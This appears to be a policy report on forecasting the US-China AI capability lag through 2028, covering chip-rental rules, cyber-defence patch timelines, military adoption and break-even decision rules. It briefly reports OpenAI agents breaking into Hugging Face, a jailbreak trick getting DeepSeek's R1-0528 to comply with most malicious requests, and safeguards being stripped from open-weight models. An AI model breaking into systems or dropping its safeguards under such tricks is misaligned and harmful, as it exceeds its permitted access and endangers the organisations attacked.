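| Sign | Date | Suggests a longer lag | Suggests a shorter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the rental rule | After comments close on 19 January 2027 | BIS keeps the 12 million TPP limit | BIS raises the limit or exempts existing rentals |
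| Licences for existing rentals | 17 February 2027 | They cover under a tenth of rented chips | They cover more than half |
| Kimi K4 | End of February 2027 | Not released by the end of September | Released on time and under four months behind |
| GLM-5.5 | End of March 2027 | Not released by the end of June | Released on time and under four months behind |
| Chinese model scores 161 on Epoch's index | 7 March 2027 | None by 18 June | One by 28 December 2026 |
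| Usable share of CXMT's HBM | End of June 2027 | Below 30% | Above 50% |
| Beijing's policy on the H200 | End of June 2027 | Imports still blocked | Beijing admits 500,000 or more |
| Flagship trained wholly on Chinese chips | End of 2027 | None within a year of the frontier | One within six months of it |
| Next CAISI or UK AISI assessment | Within two months of K4 or GLM-5.5 | General lag above nine months | General lag below four months |

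The licence deadline matters most, but its effect may be hard to judge because BIS might not publish how many licences it grants, and a few large ones would matter more than many small ones. BIS could also revise the rule after comments close, on the date given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A court could strike down part of it, given WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority. If large-scale rental continues after February for any of these reasons, a lag of a year becomes much less likely.

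The score of 161 is scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. Its 90% interval for when the Chinese trend reaches that score runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, which leaves about a 5% chance of an earlier date and 5% of a later one. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the trend, not the chance that new restrictions change it, so a date after 18 June is more likely than 5%.

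The two supply thresholds are based on known quantities. If half of CXMT's memory were usable instead of a fifth, Huawei could build two and a half times as many of the chips that depend on it. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so 500,000 H200s would replace about half of China's rented compute.

Government testers can also repeat ExploitBench, which includes 41 flaws. K3 did not gain full control of a target through any of them, while the leading American models did so through 20. If the next Chinese flagship model succeeds on ten or more, that would support the claims that the cyber gap is closing.

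### Updating on a flagship that arrives on time

If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 by the end of February 2027, Bayes' rule can be used to update the probability of each trajectory. The new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance of an on-time release under that trajectory, divided by the sum of these products for all the trajectories. The example leaves out an interruption, and its inputs are invented to show the method.

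| Lag through 2028 | Probability before | Chance that K4 is on time | Probability if it is on time | Probability if it is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year or more | 40% | 10% | 16% | 48% |
| Four to nine months | 50% | 30% | 60% | 47% |
| Almost none | 10% | 60% | 24% | 5% |

For the middle row, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 60%

An on-time release would be much more informative than a late one. It would cut the probability of a long lag from 40% to 16%, while a late release would raise it only to 48%, because most people already expect a delay.

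The result depends heavily on the 10% in the first row. Moonshot could have finished most of K4's pretraining before the licence deadline, in which case the model might arrive on time even if the restrictions are about to slow development. Raising the 10% to 25% leaves the probability of a long lag at 32%, not far below its starting value. The release after K4 would then be the better test.

K4 also has to perform well. Moonshot needs new models to raise money and could meet the date by releasing a smaller or half-finished one, so forecasters should wait for independent test results before doing the calculation. If GLM-5.5 also arrives on time, they should not repeat the whole update, because the same loophole in the rental rule could explain both releases.

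## How governments can plan with these forecasts

Knowing that China is six months behind helps a government only if it also knows what can be done in six months. That is long enough to repair some software flaws but usually too short to equip an army, and economies take years to adopt a new technology.

### What a few months are worth in cyber defence

UK AISI treats the lag in hacking ability between the best closed models and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, later put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks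 in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Suppose an American developer gives selected defenders a new model on day 0, and they take 30 days to find and confirm a flaw. Anthropic explains that the finder conventionally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Organisations then have to install the patch. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that in 2025 they took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

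| Event | Patch takes 30 days | Patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the US model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| They confirm a flaw | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| The software's maintainers publish a patch | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| Median organisation has installed it | Day 103 | Day 163 |
| Similar open-weight model arrives, four-month lag | Day 122 | Day 122 |
| Similar open-weight model arrives, seven-month lag | Day 213 | Day 213 |

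If the patch is slow and the lag is four months, the open-weight model arrives two days after the patch, so organisations have to install the patch while attackers are already using the model. If the lag is seven months, the median organisation finishes installing the patch 50 days before the model arrives.

Defenders probably do worse than the table suggests. SecurityWeek reports that organisations patched only 26% of the known-exploited flaws in 2025, so the 43-day median must leave out the many cases they never finished. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counted affected machines instead and found that 35% of cases were still open after four weeks. About 9% had no prospect of repair. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells patching tools and concludes that customers need automated ones, but Verizon also used Qualys's data. These flaws were under active attack, and organisations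 would probably be slower to patch a flaw that only an AI model had found.

Many flaws are never patched. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been patched. VulnCheck, a security company, found that after five months only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 202 flaws had been fixed. Five months is about as long as the whole preparation period. Anthropic says the slowest step is having people check each finding before reporting it.

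A well-staffed project can do much better. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But the security writer Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale, and defenders had less of a head start than the lag implies.

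A simple model shows whether defenders should want a longer lag or faster repairs. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish before two other events: a capable adversary getting a similar model by some other route, such as theft or distillation, and a public release. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ, adversaries succeed at a constant rate λ, and the public release comes after time τ, the chance of finishing first is

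μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year, meaning that a capable adversary needs about 13 months on average. Taking τ as the time until a similar Chinese open-weight model appears gives these chances:

| Defenders' average time to finish | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| 12 months | 25% | 35% | 44% |

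Slow defenders gain 19 percentage points if the lag triples from four months to 12. They gain 53 points if the lag stays at four months and they finish repairs in two. The baseline rate is an assumption, and real repairs don't happen at a constant rate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that funding maintainers and patching would help cyber defence more than lengthening the lag.

### Military use

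An army uses the models it has managed to install, which may be much older than the best ones available. If each country's forces use only models from their own country, then

US lead in the field = capability lag + Chinese adoption time − US adoption time

With a lag of six months, the US lead disappears if China's forces adopt new models six months faster than American forces do.

Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new ability in autonomous targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". It says the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is already buying systems that use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. PLA strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it.

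American experience suggests that weeks would be unusually fast. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to recognise objects in drone video, and forces in the Middle East were using it by December. Those eight months are longer than most current estimates of the lag. Hardware took longer still. In August 2023, the department launched Replicator, which promised thousands of autonomous drones and vessels within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. Anthropic's claim is most plausible for hacking, because hackers can use a new model on existing computers.

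*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, objects that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. That can be true even if the PLA uses their models, because anyone can download open weights without dealing with the developer. For military planning, how quickly each force can test and install a new model matters more than whether its country's best developer is six months ahead. Governments know how quickly their own forces can do this, and they can make the process faster.

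### The economy and exports

According to JPMorganChase, Washington expects the best models to bring a lasting advantage, while Beijing puts more emphasis on spreading good-enough AI through factories, services and foreign markets.

Beijing's "AI+" plan sets targets for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague and hard to measure. Taken literally, they imply that adoption will rise by about 6.7 percentage points a year between 2027 and 2030, so a six-month delay would leave it about 3.3 points lower than planned. An economy that starts adopting AI a year earlier could easily gain more from it than one with slightly better models.

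Whether China leads the US in AI exports depends on the measure. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, and American ones for 31%, according to Goujon and colleagues. Among the world's 20 most popular AI apps in June 2026, Chinese products had 1.3 billion monthly users, and products from the US and its partners had 1.4 billion. But AI websites from the US and its partners got about 15 times as many visits as Chinese ones. Lower prices help Chinese developers. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, nearly halved its spending on AI while using more of it, partly by sending routine work to Chinese models.

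These market shares may not last, because a company can change its model far more easily than its hardware, and many already use several models. Data centres tie customers in for longer. The United States has the advantage in data centres because Goujon and colleagues expect Chinese cloud companies to have little capacity for exports through 2030. Huawei's efforts to sell small numbers of chips to the Gulf states, Malaysia and Thailand faded under American pressure. A lead in models matters most commercially for difficult business tasks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that better models raise productivity and profits in such tasks, while consumers may not need the best.

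### Decisions that depend on the trajectory, and decisions that don't

After Kimi K3 appeared, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) identified three open questions: how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow. A government facing that uncertainty can start by separating the choices that depend on the forecast from those that don't.

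| Decision | Lag of a year or more | Four to nine months | Almost no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Keep refusing them if the refusals caused the lag | Refuse chips for large training runs, and consider licences for weaker ones | Tighten enforcement if chips leaked through, otherwise consider bargaining the controls away |
| Conditions for talks | The US can offer to slow down for months | The US can offer a pause of weeks | Both sides would have to slow down together |
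| Releasing weights of domestic models | Holding them back keeps dangerous abilities scarce for longer | Holding them back buys a few months | Holding them back delays attackers very little |

A conflict over Taiwan would override most of this, because there would be few new chips to license.

The rules for releasing domestic models also depend on who could get a similar model elsewhere. In Commey's analysis, release adds most to the abilities of people who would otherwise wait longest for a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, a capable adversary has a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year without the release, and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release therefore raises the adversary's chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Small-time criminals with no other source gain nearly the full capability, which a regulator would overlook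 by considering only whether China will soon have an equivalent. Commey compared four release policies, from tight control to minimally restricted weights, and found that each was best under some assumptions.

Four measures are worth taking on every trajectory:

- **Testing models.** Without it, a government can't tell which trajectory it is on. It would also need testers to check compliance with an agreement to slow down.
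- **Securing model weights.** A thief gets the newest model at once, however long the lag was the day before. This applies to China's developers as well.
- **Cyber defence.** Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted attacks so far have used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems. They cite a British test in which a full attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, attackers will try whether the best model is American or Chinese.
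- **Tracking chips.** It helps enforce strict controls, shows where chips go if Washington relaxes them, and could help verify an agreement.

Each still costs money, and some foreign customers will dislike owning chips that report their location. But a government can fund these measures without first settling the argument about the lag.

### When to act on an uncertain forecast

For the other decisions, a government can use a break-even rule. It should act if

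p × benefit > cost

where p is the probability that acting makes the difference. It is easy to use the wrong probability here. If China is 60% likely to fall a year behind with a chip ban and 50% likely to do so without one, p is 10%, not 60%.

Suppose a one-year ban on renting chips to Chinese companies costs $4 billion in lost business and is worth $20 billion if it works. (All the amounts here are invented.) The ban is worth imposing if p is above 4/20, or 20%. The threshold falls if the government can tell after six months whether the ban is working and drop it if not. A failure then costs only $2 billion, and the government should act if

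p × (20 − 4) > (1 − p) × 2

which is true for any p above 11%. A firm review date therefore makes it reasonable to try the ban on much weaker evidence.

An irreversible choice needs stronger evidence than a reversible one. Suppose the US government is deciding whether to let an American developer publish the weights of a model with some hacking ability. If a Chinese open-weight rival is about to appear, publishing is worth $10 billion because it keeps customers from switching to the rival. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Misuse of the published model costs $6 billion in either case. Under the simple rule, the government should allow publication if the rival is more than 60% likely to appear.

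But Washington could wait three months to see whether the rival arrives, at a cost of $1 billion in lost customers if it does. Publishing now is better than waiting only if

p × 10 − 6 > p × (10 − 1 − 6)

which requires p to be above 86%. At 70%, publishing now has an expected gain of $1 billion, and waiting has one of $2.1 billion. Nobody can recall published weights, so the chance to learn more first is worth paying for.

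If the government refuses a chip licence today, it can still grant it next month, but it cannot get back chips that have already shipped, and those chips can train models for years. This favours refusing when the evidence is evenly balanced. Refusals do push Chinese customers permanently towards Huawei, but that effect looks small through 2028.

### Controls, adoption or an end to the race

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project base their case for tighter controls on the potential benefits of a long lead. A 12-month lag would give the median organisation in the slow-patch timeline about 200 days to spare. Anthropic also expects a long lead to help with safety work and talks. It cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. If developers with weaker safeguards reach dangerous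 abilities later, the rest of the world has longer to prepare.

Anthropic also argues that a lead attracts allies, whose markets then help to extend it. This part of its argument is less convincing, because Washington's abrupt shutdown of two Anthropic models in June reminded allies that they could lose access, and a bigger American lead would make them more dependent. The security benefits also depend on defenders using the extra time, and the patching record gives little reason to assume they will.

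Goujon and colleagues would put adoption, exports and alliances first. They argue that open-weight models are turning AI models into a commodity, and that most of the lasting value will come from what people build with AI, including robots, networks and connected devices. China has a huge protected home market and makes much of the hardware, so no Western country can match its scale alone. They want the United States and its partners to pool their markets, as in their "Winning" scenario, and buy enough from each other to support alternatives to Chinese factories. They would also keep controls on chipmaking tools and computing power, so they disagree with Anthropic more about priorities than about whether to compete.

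Their strategy would still make sense if the lag disappeared. But it requires cooperation between governments that are also protecting their own companies, and most of its benefits would come in the 2030s. A minister planning for 2027 and 2028 could start building such a coalition but couldn't count on it yet.

The Cairo Review essay argues that thinking of AI as a race is dangerous. Washington has come to believe that the first country to build human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage. If Beijing believes that too, it can't safely let Washington finish first, and each side might consider attacking the other's data centres to stop it pulling ahead. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, whose factories make the chips. Neither side would know how close the other was, so either could attack because it wrongly believed the other was about to win. The essay adds that chip controls have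 cost Western companies heavily and discouraged cooperation on safety.

This gives governments a reason to publish test results and talk to each other even if they reject the rest of the argument. It also means planners should weigh the risk that pursuing a long lead will provoke a rival, a risk that Anthropic's scenarios leave out. The essay recommends direct US-China talks on advanced AI, which could include looser controls on inference chips, a revival of the international safety process that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023, open weights across the industry, a place for Chinese companies in industry safety bodies, and a wider public debate.

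Events since mid-2025 have partly contradicted it. The two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026 despite years of chip controls, so controls don't rule out talks, though they may have kept the talks modest. The proposal for open weights now looks much riskier because open-weight models have become far better at hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, a security company, found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

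A government planning through 2028 could reasonably fund the four measures that help on every trajectory, keep chip controls under regular review, and continue talking to Beijing. The best evidence for revising this plan would be a measurement of how the rental rule affects Chinese flagship models. A clear effect would strengthen Anthropic's case, while finding none by 2028 would strengthen the case for adoption.

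### Beijing's planning and the countries in between

The lag leaves Chinese systems exposed. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, calls it "one-way transparency", because American models can find flaws in Chinese systems that Chinese models can't yet find. Goujon and colleagues think this has made Beijing care more about frontier models, just when it had settled on cheap, good-enough ones. A strategy based on adoption still leaves China open to attack if its defenders have weaker tools than the attackers.

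In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models it considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities.

This makes it harder to use a single lag for cyber planning. If China doesn't release its most dangerous models publicly, criminals elsewhere will have to wait longer for them, but Chinese government hackers won't. Western defenders therefore need one forecast for the Chinese state and another for everyone who depends on public downloads, since the second lag could grow while the first shrinks.

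Other countries have to plan around the United States and China as suppliers. The two control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Few countries can hope to build their own frontier models. Besides guarantees of access and open-weight backups, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running models on domestic computers, pooling computing capacity with neighbours, and keeping skilled people in the country.

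Countries may not always be able to buy from both sides. The United States has made some trade deals, including one with Malaysia, conditional on following its export controls, and Goujon and colleagues think this condition implicitly covers Huawei's chips. A country that buys Huawei hardware could therefore put its supply from Nvidia at risk. Chinese open-weight models are easier to combine with American services. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models in its response, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers to contain the attack.

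A downloaded model can't be withdrawn, but it will fall behind newer ones. If Beijing restricts new releases, a backup that is six months behind the frontier today will be about 18 months behind in a year. A government should therefore practise switching to its backup and check whether the backup meets the needs of its hospitals or security agencies. The break-even rule applies here too. Suppose, again with invented amounts, that losing access to American models would cost a country $500 million, and that a backup costing $20 million a year would prevent half the loss. The backup pays for itself if the annual chance of a cut-off is above 8%.

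### Commissioning a forecast

A government should start with a decision and ask only for forecasts that could change it. If the break-even probability for a chip ban is 11% and independent forecasters' estimates range from 25% to 60%, narrowing that range won't affect the choice. The money would be better spent on forecasts for a decision whose break-even probability lies within the range of estimates.

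Each question should have a deadline and an agreed way to settle the answer. Forecasters asked "Will China catch up by 2028?" could disagree about what counts as catching up. A better question is "Will CAISI's first general assessment of a Chinese flagship model published in 2028 put it more than nine months behind the American frontier?" The commission should specify what to use instead if CAISI publishes nothing, such as Epoch AI's index with a stated rule for when one model has caught up with another. It should also fix the list of tests, since changing their weights can change the estimated lag by months.

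To learn what a policy would do, the government can ask a conditional pair:

- How likely is a lag above nine months if BIS keeps its limit on chip rental through 2027?
- How likely is it if BIS withdraws the limit by June 2027?

If the answers are 45% and 25%, the difference of 20 percentage points is a first estimate of p for the break-even rule. In the earlier example, this estimate only just reaches the threshold for a ban without a review but is well above the threshold for a ban with one.

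The policy may not account for all of the difference. BIS might keep the limit because relations with China had worsened, and Beijing might then change its own policies in ways that also affect the lag. Planners can reduce this problem by asking what would happen if a court struck the rule down, because judges would mostly consider whether BIS had the authority to make it, which has little to do with how fast Chinese models are improving.

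Forecasters and the suppliers of their data should disclose their employers, clients and investments, and any policies they have argued for. A conflict of interest is no reason to exclude someone who knows the industry well, but a government shouldn't rely on American developers alone to estimate how much distillation helps their rivals. The same organisation shouldn't both forecast the lag and judge whether the forecast was right. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so UK AISI or Epoch AI could provide a second measurement.

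The commission should ask several teams for probabilities, publish their Brier scores, and compare those scores with that of a simple forecast that the lag will stay at seven months. A team that can't beat the simple forecast over a few dozen questions adds little. The teams should also explain their reasoning so that officials can adjust a forecast if a rule changes between reviews.

Governments should schedule forecast reviews around the dates when officials can act. American agencies usually send their spending requests to the White House in September for a financial year that begins 13 months later. Money requested in September 2027 would pay for testing and cyber defence from October 2028, by which time several new generations of models will probably have appeared. Forecasts used for budgeting need to look at least that far ahead and should arrive by August. Licensing decisions can use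 shorter forecasts. Officials should first review these in March 2027, after the deadline for existing chip rentals, and again once independent testers have assessed China's next flagship model.
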